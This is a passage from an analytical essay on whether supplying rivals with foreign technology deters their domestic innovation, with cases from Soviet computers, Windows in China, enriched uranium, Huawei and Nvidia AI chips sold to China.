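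The counterargument is that the Soviet Union was already behind before the copying began. The historian Valery Shilov, in *The Development of Computing in the USSR in Comparison with the USA*, blames nostalgic memoirs for the idea that copying destroyed a Soviet golden age. A classified review in 1955 counted four Soviet computers against 2,284 American ones. In 1967, before the decree, the computer scientist Anatoly Kitov told Brezhnev that the United States had nearly 30,000 computers and the Soviet Union slightly more than 1,000, many of them obsolete. Przhiyalkovsky recalls that Anatoly Dorodnitsyn, who chaired the 1967 commission, put Soviet software in 1969 at roughly the American level of 1960.

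The decree also fits badly with the idea that Moscow gave up. Researchers could not read it until 2025, when Bodrova, Kalinov and Krasivskaya (2025), in *The Decree of the Council of Ministers of the USSR*, found that it ordered a domestic expansion, with plans to make 24,300 computers by 1975, build 40 new factories and rebuild 56 others. It set aside only 3 to 4 million roubles to buy foreign samples of chipmaking equipment, while planned computer output for 1968 alone was worth 432 million roubles.

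Funding soon fell to little more than a third of the plan, and by March 1971 officials had no budget for six of the promised factories. In their later paper, Bodrova and colleagues attribute the decision to copy mainly to the need to move funds to new oil and gas fields, along with a habit of copying foreign models and a wish for quick results. In that account, the IBM design appealed to a government that had already decided to spend less, so the cuts were not entirely due to the design's availability.

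Even so, the copies displaced earlier Soviet models and led to the winding down of original design work, as Bodrova and colleagues accept. This gives the deterrence claim real support. But copying reduced the effort put into computing far less than it reduced original design. The joint programme employed some 20,000 scientists and engineers and 300,000 other workers. Original Soviet design survived mainly where the armed forces wanted it, as in the Elbrus supercomputers that the BESM-6 team's institute built from the late 1970s.

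In 1969 Bashir Rameev, who had designed the Soviet Ural computers, proposed switching from IBM's architecture to a related one used by the British company ICL and the German company Siemens, because those companies were willing to help. The deputy minister Mikhail Sulim agreed. They lost the argument, and both left the project. Cappiello quotes Sulim as later saying that of two possible paths, "we chose the wrong one." If Sulim meant the 1969 choice, both paths were foreign, and he regretted copying a company that would not cooperate.

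IBM and Washington gained little leverage because they could not recall a copied design, only make the next one harder to copy. The bloc asked for a blanket licence to IBM's newer system software but didn't get one, and IBM was moving more of that software into proprietary microcode. The CIA expected Moscow to respond with more espionage against IBM. *Selling the Russians the Rope?*, a 1981 RAND report, concluded that controls on sales probably didn't matter much either way. It found that imported technology had not visibly improved the Soviet ability to innovate and had sometimes weakened it, but that the main barriers lay in Soviet institutions. The dependence ended with the Soviet state, when cheap Western personal computers arrived in large numbers and the Ryad machines went out of service.

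### Windows and Linux in China

Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates described a loose dependence strategy in a 1998 talk at the University of Washington. He said Chinese customers bought about three million computers a year but did not pay for the software. Gates said that if they were going to steal it anyway, "we want them to steal ours", because they would become "sort of addicted" and Microsoft would "somehow figure out how to collect" within a decade. IT Pro's *A question of piracy* gives the full remark. Lutnick also used the word "addicted" when talking about chips 27 years later.

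The "somehow" suggests that Gates was making the best of a loss that Microsoft could not prevent, but the commercial reasoning was still sound. Fortune (2018) quotes him as saying in 2007 that Windows competed more easily with Linux where piracy was common, because people could get "the real thing" for the same price. The Windows and Linux model also supports this reasoning.

The remark did Microsoft lasting political harm. China's official media reprinted it often, and it became a focus for criticism of the company, according to a press report reposted by the Chinese site Blogchina. The 2008 Chinese commentary *Microsoft's Laissez Faire is Actually An "Opium War"*, translated by Watching America, described Microsoft's tolerance of piracy as a deliberate plan to get the country hooked on its software and then charge for it.

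By then, Beijing had been funding alternatives for years. The Chinese Academy of Sciences launched Red Flag Linux around 2000, and the National University of Defense Technology began work on Kylin, a system for government and military use, in 2001. Neither won over ordinary users, who already had Windows for almost nothing and wanted the games, office programs and banking software that ran on it. Red Flag's developer closed in 2014.

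Private developers suffered more from free Windows software than the state's projects did. In the early 1990s Kingsoft's WPS was the leading Chinese word processor, but it lost most of its users to Microsoft Word, which few of them paid for. In this case cheap foreign technology damaged a domestic company with a good product, much as the strategy's advocates would predict. Yet Kingsoft survived, made a compatible and mostly free office suite, and now has several hundred million users. A competitor that loses its market can recover if it keeps its engineers and someone continues to pay them.

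Microsoft never found a good way to get Chinese users of pirated Windows to pay. In October 2008 it released an update that turned the desktop background black every hour on computers with pirated copies. Chinese users were furious, and Microsoft backed away from anything stronger. Fortune describes its later offer of free Windows 10 upgrades, even to users of pirated copies, as a capitulation. In June 2024 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Congress that China provided about 1.5% of the company's revenue.

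Microsoft also made concessions to China. In 2003 it agreed to let the Chinese government inspect the Windows source code, and in 2017 it worked with a state-owned electronics group to produce a special edition of Windows 10 for Chinese officials. Microsoft was in a weak bargaining position because it had a very large number of users who didn't pay and one very important customer, the state.

The state has since used its own purchasing power. It barred Windows 8 from central government purchases in 2014, and in 2019 ordered public offices to replace foreign computers and software within three years. A later instruction reportedly set 2027 as the deadline for state-owned companies. The replacements for Windows are Kylin and UOS, both of which use Linux. Windows still runs most of the other desktop computers in China. After more than 25 years, no official campaign has ended the use of Windows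 or lock-in among households and private firms, but Beijing has been able to order state bodies to switch, and they are the part of the market that matters most for political leverage.

### American enriched uranium

The uranium case is the closest to a deliberate dependence strategy, and it worked for more than a decade. Most power reactors need uranium with 3% to 5% of the isotope U-235, while natural uranium has 0.7%. Raising that share is called enrichment, and a plant that enriches reactor fuel can also make material for bombs. The United States had built three very large enrichment plants for its weapons programme and had spare capacity by the late 1950s. Selling enriched uranium cheaply to allies promoted American reactors and gave those allies less reason to develop enrichment technology, which Washington did not want to spread.

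The six countries that founded Euratom, the European atomic energy community, were studying a joint enrichment plant in 1956. That November the US Atomic Energy Commission published a price for enriched uranium well below what the Europeans could expect to achieve themselves. In early 1957 it assured a visiting Euratom delegation that supplies would be adequate, and the plan for a joint plant went no further.

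This is deterrence as Gallini described it, with a cheap fuel contract in place of the licence. The American offer also drew Europe towards American light-water reactors, which cannot run on natural uranium. Britain and France had developed reactors that could, but France abandoned its design for the American one in 1969. Each new light-water reactor added decades of demand for enrichment, which only the United States then sold in quantity outside the communist world.

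The deterrent failed with countries that had another reason to build enrichment plants. Britain had one at Capenhurst from the 1950s and France opened one at Pierrelatte in the 1960s, both for weapons. Cheaper reactor fuel could not meet that need. In the terms of the break-even example, the security bonus was already larger than anything the supplier could offer.

German and Dutch scientists also continued low-cost civilian research on the gas centrifuge, a fast-spinning cylinder that separates uranium isotopes with a small fraction of the electricity that the American plants used. In 1960 Washington persuaded both governments to classify the work, which slowed the technology's spread but did not stop it. In March 1970 Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands signed the Treaty of Almelo to develop centrifuges together, which led to the company Urenco. European enrichment began before the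 crisis of confidence, while American supply was still reliable, because a better technology had appeared and customers expected large future demand.

In the 1970s, efforts to develop other sources of nuclear fuel grew from a hedge into an industry. In 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission required customers to sign long, fixed commitments about eight years before the first delivery. In mid-1974 it stopped taking orders because existing contracts had filled its capacity, and it told some foreign customers that their contracts were only conditional. Although the cause was a shortage of capacity rather than a hostile government, buyers who had planned whole reactor fleets around this supply learned that they had little say over it.

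France had already organised Eurodif, a consortium with Belgium, Italy, Spain and at first Sweden, in 1973. Its plant at Tricastin opened in 1979 and could eventually supply about 90 large reactors. The plant used gaseous diffusion, the same old, electricity-intensive method the Americans used, but the partners paid for it anyway. The US share of the enrichment market outside the communist world fell from nearly all to about half by the mid-1980s.

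The United States then tried to use the dependence that remained. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978, it demanded new terms from customers, including the right to approve the reprocessing of spent fuel, which yields plutonium. Deliveries to the European Community stopped for about three months that year, until the Europeans agreed to hold talks. They did not agree to the terms, and US presidents waived the requirement every year until a new agreement took effect in 1996. The United States also refused to keep fuelling India's Tarapur reactors unless India opened all its nuclear sites to inspection. India did not concede, and turned to France for the fuel in 1982.

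The pressure worked better on governments that depended on the United States for more than fuel. In 1976, South Korea gave up a plan to buy a French reprocessing plant after American officials threatened reactor financing and wider security cooperation. Its reliance on American troops probably influenced the decision more than its need for American uranium.

The United States itself eventually came to depend on foreign enrichment. The last of its old enrichment plants closed in 2013, and the largest plant now operating in the country belongs to Urenco. By the early 2020s Russia supplied about a quarter of the enriched uranium that American reactors used. Congress banned these imports in 2024 to end that dependence, with waivers until the end of 2027.

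### Android and HarmonyOS

Google publishes the core of Android, the operating system on most of the world's smartphones, as open source software that anyone may use. It licenses the rest, including the Play Store, Maps and the background services that many apps need, only to phone makers that accept its conditions. The European Commission fined Google €4.34 billion in 2018, partly because those conditions kept manufacturers from selling phones with unapproved versions of Android. Google wanted lock-in for commercial reasons, but the US government later made use of it too.

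In May 2019 Washington placed Huawei, then the second-largest smartphone maker, on a trade blacklist, and Google stopped supplying its services for new Huawei models. Huawei could still use Android's open-source core, which nobody could withdraw. Two months earlier its consumer chief, Richard Yu, had told a German newspaper that the company had its own operating systems ready as a fallback. Huawei had not put one on a phone because Android was better for its customers. Access to Android had delayed the launch of a domestic system but had not stopped Huawei from developing one.

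The effect of the cutoff depended on where Huawei's phones were sold. Google had withdrawn its search service from mainland China in 2010 and most of its other services were unavailable there, so Chinese buyers noticed little. In Europe, where Huawei had about a fifth of phone sales, a phone without the Play Store was hard to sell, and Huawei's business there collapsed. A second set of American rules in 2020 cut off Huawei's supply of advanced chips. Its shipments fell from 240 million phones in 2019 to about 35 million in 2021, by which time it had also sold its Honor brand. Most of that fall came from the loss of chips, so the figures overstate what losing Google alone would have done.

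Huawei announced HarmonyOS in August 2019 and began moving its Chinese phones to it in June 2021. The early versions still contained much of Android's open-source code and ran Android apps, so Huawei avoided the shortage of compatible apps that had defeated Red Flag Linux. Huawei didn't release a version that could not run Android apps until October 2024, and by then it had enough phones in use to persuade the big Chinese app makers to rewrite their apps. Shenzhen, where Huawei is based, published a plan to support that work.

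Counterpoint Research, a market-research firm, estimated that HarmonyOS had 17% of Chinese smartphone sales in the first quarter of 2024, up from 8% a year before and just ahead of Apple's iOS. Its worldwide share was about 4%. Its Chinese share stayed at roughly a sixth to a fifth through 2025, and in October 2025 Huawei counted 23 million devices on the version without Android. Huawei had also begun selling laptops with HarmonyOS in May 2025, after its American licence to use Windows had reportedly expired.

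Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo, Chinese companies that sell in the same market as Huawei but never lost Google's licence, still use Android. The cutoff is therefore the most likely reason that Huawei built a full replacement, though Huawei also had far more engineers and its own chip designers. It is hard to point to a concession that Beijing made to get Huawei off the blacklist. President Trump offered to relax the restrictions when trade talks with China resumed in June 2019, but Huawei stayed on the list. The cutoff did great damage to Huawei, but it also gave China a third mobile operating system, one that American firms do not control.

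### What separated lasting dependence from the rest

| Case | Who wanted dependence | Domestic work | Leverage gained | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet copy of IBM | Nobody at IBM | Original design shrank, production grew | Almost none | Soviet collapse |
| Windows in China | Microsoft, loosely | Private developers lost ground, state projects continued | Little | Has ended only in government offices |
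| American uranium | US government | Civilian plants delayed by over a decade | Some, mainly over close allies | Capacity shortage, then European plants |
| Android and Huawei | Google, for commercial reasons | Replacement held back until 2019 | Damage, few concessions | American cutoff |

Four famous cases cannot show how often a dependence strategy succeeds. Observers remember dramatic reversals and easily overlook countries that bought a foreign product, never considered building their own and never quarrelled with the supplier. Many countries have used Windows or imported reactor fuel in this way for decades. A fair sample would probably make dependence look more durable, but it would probably not make leverage look stronger, because nobody tried to use leverage in those overlooked cases.

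The cases are more useful for showing when widespread use of a product gives its supplier leverage. The most important condition was whether users could copy the product. The Soviet engineers and the Chinese Windows users had copies that kept working whatever the supplier did, whereas reactor operators had to keep buying fuel. Users of a hosted AI model also depend on continued supply, while users of an open-weight model can keep running their copies.

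Utilities had to keep buying enriched uranium, but that alone did not keep them dependent on the United States, because enriched uranium from France works as well as enriched uranium from Tennessee. Europe's utilities could change supplier without changing their reactors, so their dependence lasted only until another supplier built a plant. Network effects were weak for uranium but strong for Windows, whose users could not switch as easily because they relied on programs that other companies had written for it. Huawei's European customers relied on the Play Store in the same way. Where network effects were strong, dependence lasted for decades despite official opposition, and Nvidia hopes its chip software will have the same effect.

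Secrecy mattered less than one might expect. The Atomic Energy Commission presented its uranium price as ordinary commerce, and Europe quietly abandoned its plant. Gates publicly announced his aim of making Chinese users dependent, and they went on copying Windows because they cared about the software. But his announcement gave the Chinese government an argument for funding alternatives that had no commercial future at the time.

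Government determination succeeded when it came with protected buyers and people who already knew how to build the technology. Europe had its utilities and its centrifuge engineers. Huawei had Chinese customers who did not need Google and a team that had been working on an operating system before the blacklist. Determination alone was not enough. Beijing supported Linux for well over a decade, but it gained little use outside government offices. The Soviet Union ordered 40 new factories but soon cut the funding to little more than a third of the plan. China's AI developers have both protected buyers and experienced engineers, so they look much more like Huawei in 2019 than the Soviet computer industry in 1967.

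## Statistical studies of what cutoffs do to domestic innovation

No one can know what Huawei would have built if Google had kept supplying it, so economists estimate the effect of a cutoff by comparing firms or regions that lost a foreign supply with similar ones that kept it. Their usual method, difference-in-differences, compares how much each group changed. Suppose firms that lost a supplier went from 10 patents a year to 16 after the cutoff, while firms that kept theirs went from 10 to 14. The cutoff then accounts for 2 of the 6 extra patents, because the other 4 would probably have come anyway. This reasoning holds only if patenting would have grown equally in both groups without the cutoff. Researchers cannot observe that, so they check whether it grew equally in earlier years.

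### British yarn and French mills

In the late eighteenth century Britain mechanised cotton spinning, but France largely did not. In 1790 France had about 900 spinning jennies and Britain had 18,000. Britain sold its yarn across Europe but banned the export of spinning machines and the emigration of skilled workers. During the Napoleonic Wars, France tried to shut British goods out of the Continent. The blockade made it much more expensive to get British goods into northern France, but smugglers kept bringing cotton goods into the south through Gibraltar, Malta and, after 1808, Spain. Northern mills therefore gained much more protection from British competition than southern ones, for military reasons unrelated to cotton.

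*Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption* (Juhász 2018) treats this difference as a natural experiment. The details here come from the 2015 working version. Juhász measured spinning capacity as mechanical spindles per thousand inhabitants in 88 French departments (administrative districts) in 1803 and 1812, and used a shipping newspaper, Lloyd's List, to reconstruct the cheapest route from London to each department before and during the wars. A department at the 75th percentile of the increase in trade costs gained more capacity than one at the 25th percentile, and the gap was about equal to the average department's capacity in 1812. The total number of spindles across the French Empire rose from about 380,000 to 1.4 million, while many southern departments stagnated and some lost mills to bankruptcy.

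The main threat to this result is that the wars disrupted regions in many other ways, so Juhász ran the same test on wool spinning and leather tanning, two industries that traded less with Britain, and found no similar effect. A small effect appeared for 1794 to 1803, before the disruption, but it disappeared after Juhász accounted for how close each department was to large towns. A comparison between regions cannot fully separate new capacity from capacity that moved north, although relocation alone cannot explain why total capacity nearly quadrupled.

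The early advantage lasted. Each additional spindle that a department had in 1812 because of the blockade led to about three more in 1840 and five or six more in 1887. But France kept barriers against British textiles for decades after the wars, so these later figures reflect both the blockade and the trade protection that followed it.

### Rare earths after 2010

Another well-studied case involves rare earths, with China as the supplier. These are 17 metals that manufacturers use in small quantities in magnets, batteries and catalysts. China mined 98% of the world's output in 2009. In July 2010 it cut its export quota for the rest of the year by 72%, and that autumn it halted shipments during a dispute with Japan. Prices rose 10-fold to 45-fold, depending on the metal. China dropped its quotas in 2015 after losing a case at the World Trade Organization.

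*Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains* (Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues, 2025) calculates how much each manufacturing industry relied on rare earths, directly and through its suppliers, and how hard those metals were to replace. It compares more and less exposed industries from 2002 to 2018. Outside China, an industry one standard deviation more exposed than average produced 7.4% more patents on saving or replacing rare earths after 2010. Its exports also grew 0.35 percentage points a year faster. Inside China, where factories still had plentiful supplies, exposed industries did not patent significantly more.

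Electric cars and wind turbines, which use many rare-earth magnets, took off in the same years and might explain the surge in patents. Alfaro and colleagues adjusted for each industry's total patenting, subsidies and export demand. The timing also supports their case, since the surge faded after 2015 while the green industries kept growing. They used a language model to pick out the relevant patents, and one that it selected covers rubber for golf balls, so the count probably includes some inventions that had little to do with the embargo.

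Buyers responded mostly by using less of the metals. A Korean firm, Daesung Electric, filed a patent for a position sensor that needs no rare-earth magnet, citing the recent price rise. New sources of supply came slowly. The American mine at Mountain Pass reopened in 2015 but soon closed again when its owner went bankrupt. China still does about 90% of the world's rare-earth processing, and in April 2025 it restricted exports again. A temporary cutoff can therefore stimulate much innovation and still leave buyers dependent, if they find it cheaper to use less than to build a replacement.

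### The American rule of 2007

The strongest evidence on China comes from a June 2007 US rule that restricted sales to China of civilian goods that could also help its armed forces. The draft rule covered 77 product categories, but officials removed 18 after public comments and a review. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared Chinese firms that had imported any of the 59 restricted products with firms that had imported only the other 18.

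The restricted firms' imports of the controlled goods from the United States fell by 89.5% in value relative to the comparison group. Their imports of those goods from all countries fell by 55.4%, so other foreign suppliers filled only part of the gap. Spending on research and development (R&D) rose by 49.1% and patent applications by 41.3%, and most of the increase came from private firms. Sales fell by 3.4%. Patents rose in fields both related and unrelated to the controlled goods, which suggests that firms were changing their products as well as replacing lost parts.

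Their Chinese suppliers responded more narrowly. Suppliers of the restricted goods filed 361% more patents related to those goods, with no significant increase in other patents. The percentage is large because the starting number was very small. The increase was about 0.07 patents per supplier per year, or roughly 90 a year across the 1,321 suppliers in the sample.

The comparison has weaknesses. Officials removed the 18 products partly because they had less military value or because other countries sold them, so the two groups of importers already differed. Beijing also launched a long-term science plan in 2006 that favoured strategic technologies, and may have given more help to the same fields that worried US officials. When Liu and colleagues matched each restricted firm with a very similar unrestricted one, the patent results held up but the rise in R&D spending was no longer statistically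 significant. They also reconstructed the supplier relationships from tax records that begin in 2014, so they may have missed suppliers that failed or changed customers before then.

### The Entity List

The Entity List names foreign organisations that American exporters may not supply without a licence, and officials refuse licences by default for most Chinese firms on it. The US government rarely used the list against Chinese companies before 2018 and has since added hundreds. Researchers have studied its effects many times, and they disagree about whether it increases or reduces innovation in China.

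Some studies found that domestic innovation accelerated after cutoffs. *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China*, which covers companies on the Chinese stock exchanges, reports that patent applications and R&D both rose after companies were added to the Entity List, mainly in firms with strong competitors and high costs. *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment*, a study of manufacturers, finds that R&D intensity rose by 16.58% in the following year and attributes the increase partly to government subsidies.

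R&D intensity is usually research spending divided by assets or sales, so it can rise because a firm shrinks, even if the firm spends no more on research. Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, therefore measured R&D spending and assets separately. They paired each newly listed firm with an unlisted one that had similar productivity, capital, ownership and subsidies. R&D spending did not change significantly, but assets fell by about 6%, which alone would raise the ratio by about 6%. Government subsidies rose by around 23%. These estimates describe mostly the first year, and a second method found no significant change in assets either. The result casts doubt on the reported increases but does not show that listing has no effect.

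Other studies found that export controls harmed innovation. *Research on the Influence of Export Control on Chinese Enterprise Innovation*, by Yu, Wang and Zhang, used data from 2010 to 2017 and found that controls reduced innovation in the short term, partly by lowering the quality of imported products. *Technological Decoupling?*, a 2024 World Bank study by Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, compared firms that were added to the list between 2013 and 2019 with unlisted firms that had similar patent records. Listed firms filed 9.9% fewer patents, or 14.0% fewer after adjusting for quality using later citations.

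The whole decline came from firms that had previously worked with American inventors. Firms without such partners filed no fewer patents, and on some measures filed more. The harm thus came mainly from lost collaboration, whereas a company that loses access to an AI model loses a tool, which is more like losing an imported component than losing a collaborator. Cao and colleagues also found that patenting fell modestly in fields that use the listed firms' technology and rose modestly in fields that supply it.

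That pattern fits the 2007 study, in which domestic suppliers of the restricted goods concentrated their new research on those goods. This matters because the dependence strategy is meant to discourage domestic suppliers. A Chinese bank that loses an American model is like the importer, and a Chinese model developer that gains the bank's business is like the domestic supplier. Studies that look only at the firms on the list can miss these suppliers.

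The largest estimates concern company finances. Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, found that listing reduced revenue by 58%, employment by 33% and assets by 36%, but hardly changed measures of solvency. Of the 1,227 Chinese firms on the list, only 149 had enough data. The researchers required at least three years of accounts after listing. This excludes firms that collapsed quickly, which partly explains their conclusion that listed firms usually survive. They also could not see whether a listed firm had moved business to a new affiliate, which would make the losses look larger than they were.

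The evidence on productivity also conflicts. Hayakawa and Yang found that income per employee rose after listing. The averages that Albertson and colleagues report, taken at face value, imply that revenue per employee fell by more than a third. One sample contains only publicly traded companies, while the other includes private firms that researchers could follow for longer.

A study that ignores lost sales may wrongly attribute the resulting decline in innovation to the loss of American technology. A Chinese firm that is added to the list may lose foreign buyers along with its American suppliers, and many firms also faced new American tariffs from 2018. Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Market Contraction and Innovation Divergence*, found that greater exposure to those tariffs reduced patent filings. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) reports that Chinese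 applications for patents abroad fell in fields that American technology restrictions covered, and attributes the fall to the shrinking American market.

| Study | Period | Outcome | Change after controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 2000–2013 | R&D spending | +49.1% |
| Yu and colleagues | 2010–2017 | Innovation | Fell in the short term |
| Cao and colleagues | 2006–2021 | Patents | −9.9% |
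| *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* | 2017–2022 | Patents and R&D | Rose |
| Hayakawa and Yang | 2015–2022 | R&D spending | No significant change |
| Albertson and colleagues | 2012–2024 | Revenue | −58% |

### The objection that China's drive came first

Supporters of controls point out that China's effort to make its own chips began before the restrictions, so the restrictions cannot have started it. Beijing published national guidelines for the chip industry in June 2014 and set up a state investment fund that September. In 2015 its Made in China 2025 plan set targets for domestic production. Washington added Huawei to its Entity List in 2019 and restricted sales of advanced chips to China as a whole in October 2022.

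The controls could still have sped up a trend that was already under way. In the patent example at the start of this section, the firms were improving before the cutoff, and the cutoff added two patents to the four that would have come anyway. To detect such an increase, a researcher has to check whether growth changed at the date of the cutoff, and whether it changed more for restricted products than for products that the same government programme supported but Washington did not restrict. Simply comparing China before and after 2019 would attribute the whole trend to the controls. *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (2026) offers one way to measure that trend, by matching scientific phrases in Chinese patents to the countries whose research papers contain them.

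The study of the 2007 restrictions answers part of the objection. Its data end in 2013, so the chip programme of 2014 cannot explain its results, and the restricted firms' patents and R&D showed no unusual growth before 2007. The evidence for chips since 2014 is thinner. The first phase of the state chip fund raised about 139 billion yuan, the second, in 2019, had 204 billion, and the third, in 2024, had 344 billion. The fund grew faster after the controls than before them, as one would expect if controls sped up the programme, but three figures are too few to rule out that Beijing would have spent the money anyway.

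Comparing listed with unlisted firms can also understate the effect of the controls. If the controls led Beijing to spend more on all Chinese chip firms, unlisted firms would benefit too, and the difference between the two groups would be too small. The comparison can overstate the effect as well, because Hayakawa and Yang found that firms with larger subsidies were more likely to be listed in the first place. A listed firm may later get more money because Beijing is compensating it, which is an effect of the cutoff, or because Washington and Beijing had identified the same firms as important, which is not.

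### Patents, substitutes and the world frontier

A country can produce more patents, or its own version of a product, without matching the best foreign one. France, for example, built a large cotton-spinning industry, but *The Napoleonic blockade & the infant industry argument* (pseudoerasmus, 2016), a post on an economic history blog, cites estimates that the industry's output per worker in the late 1850s was about 40% of Britain's. French yarn and cloth cost about 25% more than British, although French wages were more than a third lower. Pseudoerasmus suspects that decades of protection, including a ban on British textiles that lasted until 1860, helped to keep the industry backward.

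Juhász replied that it was hard to see how France would otherwise have moved into factory production so early. The blockade helped France adopt an existing technology, but it did not bring French mills up to the British standard. Juhász also told the American Economic Association (2017) that the argument for protecting young industries works only for countries that are not already at the technological frontier. That condition fits China's chipmakers better than its model developers, who are only months behind and have less left to copy.

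Patent counts are a poor guide to innovation at the frontier. The 2007 study counts utility patents, which protect minor improvements, together with invention patents, although the number of invention patents granted by China's patent office also rose. The World Bank team found a larger decline in patents after adjusting for citations than in the raw count. Academic research shows a similar loss of quality. Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2025) studied the China Initiative, an American law-enforcement programme launched in 2018 that made joint research with China more difficult. Chinese researchers with earlier American collaborators received 6% fewer citations a year as a result, compared with colleagues who had worked with Europeans.

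### Chinese AI research since October 2022

No published study appears to have measured Chinese AI research since the October 2022 chip controls against a comparison group. The model cutoffs of 2024 and 2026 are even more recent. The chip controls are hard to study this way because they apply to the whole country, leaving no unaffected Chinese firms to compare. OpenAI also released ChatGPT less than eight weeks after the controls took effect, and AI research then grew almost everywhere.

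The cutoff was also incomplete. *Whack-a-Chip* (2024) describes how major Chinese AI companies kept obtaining restricted chips, and it examines Tencent's code for signs of which chips the company trained on. Tencent released a strong model, Hunyuan-Large, despite the controls. Case studies like this cannot show whether the controls slowed Tencent or pushed it to use its chips more efficiently, because nobody knows what it would have released with unlimited access.

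A better test would compare branches of AI that need a lot of computing power with branches that need little, then compare that difference in China with the difference in countries that could still buy the chips. If Chinese researchers fell behind only in the computing-heavy branches, the chip shortage would be the likely cause. If they published more on ways to save computing power, that would resemble the rare-earth response.

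### What happens when supply continues

Evidence that cutoffs speed up a rival's research does not prove that continued supply slows it down. Suppose a rival's research grows by 10% a year while it can buy the foreign product and by 15% a year after a cutoff. Its research would double in about five years after a cutoff, but it would still double in a little over seven years with uninterrupted supply. Supply deters research only if it keeps research below the level it would have reached had the foreign product never been available. The Chinese studies do not measure this, because they compare firms that lost a product they were already using with firms that did not.

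Restoring supply would not necessarily undo the effect of a cutoff, either. Firms and officials who have been through one will expect another, and in the break-even example, a higher expected risk makes building worthwhile even when the foreign product is back on sale.

Two of the studies bear more directly on whether continued supply deters domestic innovation. Southern French mills stagnated or failed while British cotton goods kept arriving, and rare-earth patenting subsided after China lifted its quotas. Both findings fit the claim that it does, but the second is only a pattern on a graph, and patenting may have fallen because the easiest ways to save rare earths had already been found. The southern mills also lacked a government determined to support them. Napoleon disliked cotton because France had to import the raw material, and in 1810 he offered a prize of a million francs for a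 machine that could spin flax.

China's chipmakers were in a different position. Beijing set up its chip fund in 2014, when Chinese companies could still buy most of the American chips they wanted. Supporters of controls cite that date to show that controls did not start China's drive, but it also counts against the dependence strategy, because the drive began while American chips were still largely available.

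## AI chips in China, 2022 to 2026

Between 2022 and 2026, the US government restricted, permitted, banned and again permitted the sale of AI chips to China. This is the closest there has been to a test of selling a rival country slightly better technology than it can make itself. The test is imperfect because the terms changed about once a year and both governments interfered with sales.

### What CUDA does

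Nvidia's AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which contain thousands of small arithmetic units that work at the same time. To use them well, a programmer has to split a job into pieces, move data to the right part of the memory at the right moment and combine the results. Nvidia's CUDA software provides the tools for this. Programmers can write their own small parallel programs, called kernels, or use kernels that Nvidia's engineers have already tuned for tasks such as multiplying large matrices, which is most of the computation in training or running a model. Another library manages communication between chips, since training a large model can require thousands of them for weeks.

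Few AI researchers write CUDA code themselves. Most use PyTorch, a free programming framework that Meta first developed, which calls Nvidia's libraries in the background. A bank that runs a standard model through PyTorch therefore depends on CUDA only indirectly, and another chipmaker can win its business by supplying a version of PyTorch that calls different libraries. The companies that train the largest models depend on CUDA most, because they write their own kernels to get more speed out of each chip, and that code does not run on another company's hardware without a rewrite or a translator.

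Nvidia's hold is stronger because so many people use its chips. Researchers usually release new code for Nvidia chips first, and engineers who run into an error can often find a fix that someone else has published.

### Moving a model to Ascend

Huawei's AI chips are called Ascend, and its counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA is CANN. In July 2025 Rhodium Group still judged CUDA far easier to deploy and maintain than CANN.

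An engineer moving a model to Huawei's chips first installs Huawei's adapter for PyTorch, which redirects each operation to its equivalent in CANN. Standard operations need few changes. Where CANN has no equivalent, or only a slow one, the engineer has to write a new kernel for a processor that arranges its memory and arithmetic units differently. The team then checks that the model still gives the same answers, because small differences in rounding can build up over a long training run. Finally, it has to rework how the model is divided among the chips and how the chips exchange results.

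The main drawback is usually lost speed. Suppose a training run takes 30 days on H200s, which have 32% more processing power than Huawei's 910C. If the new software uses the Huawei chip's capacity only 70% as well as the old software used Nvidia's (an invented figure), the same number of 910Cs would need about 57 days. The weaker chip accounts for about 10 of the 27 extra days and the immature software for the other 17. More engineering can eliminate the delay from the software, but eliminating the rest would take a better chip or more chips.

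Running a finished model, known as inference, is easier to move to a different chip than training is. The developer has one fixed program to adapt and can divide customers' requests among small groups of chips, so a faulty chip disrupts a few replies instead of a job that spans thousands of chips. For example, the Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model on Huawei's Ascend chips, met repeated technical failures, and went back to Nvidia for training while keeping Ascend for inference. Training on Ascend is still possible. Earlier in 2025, Huawei researchers described training a language model with 135 billion parameters on 8,192 Ascend chips.

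Huawei is also reportedly writing translation software that would let programs written for CUDA run on Ascend. Rhodium Group compared this to how early versions of HarmonyOS were compatible with Android.

### Chips designed around the rules

The US export controls of October 2022 applied to chips that combined high computing power with fast links to other chips. Nvidia kept the computing power of its A100 chip, slowed the link from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second, and sold this version in China as the A800. It made a similar version of the newer H100, called the H800. DeepSeek said it used 2,048 H800s to train V3, the model behind the R1 system that alarmed American investors in January 2025. In October 2023 Washington replaced the link-speed limit with limits on computing power and its density, which ended sales of both chips.

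Nvidia then responded with the H20. It has much less raw computing power, which makes it a poor choice for training large models, but its fast memory suits inference. The H20 scores 2,368 on total processing performance, the American government's main measure, while Huawei's 910C scores 12,032. But the H20 can move 4.0 terabytes a second to and from its memory, compared with 3.2 for the 910C, and memory speed often limits how fast a chip can generate text. Whether the H20 was "slightly better" than China's best chip therefore depends on the task. A government applying the timing rule has to choose one measure, and buyers may care about another.

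Chinese companies bought the H20 in large numbers. Nvidia's revenue from China and Hong Kong, which includes its other products, rose from $10.3 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2024 to $17.1 billion the following year.

The Trump administration banned sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in a letter to the company on 9 April 2025, the same day it raised tariffs on Chinese goods to 125%. When it reversed the ban in July, it had still not published a rule to put the letter into effect, Rhodium Group noted. In August it added a condition that the government would receive 15% of the revenue from these sales. Chinese buyers had learned that the administration could cut off their supply with a private letter and restore it in a trade negotiation.

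### Beijing turns buyers away

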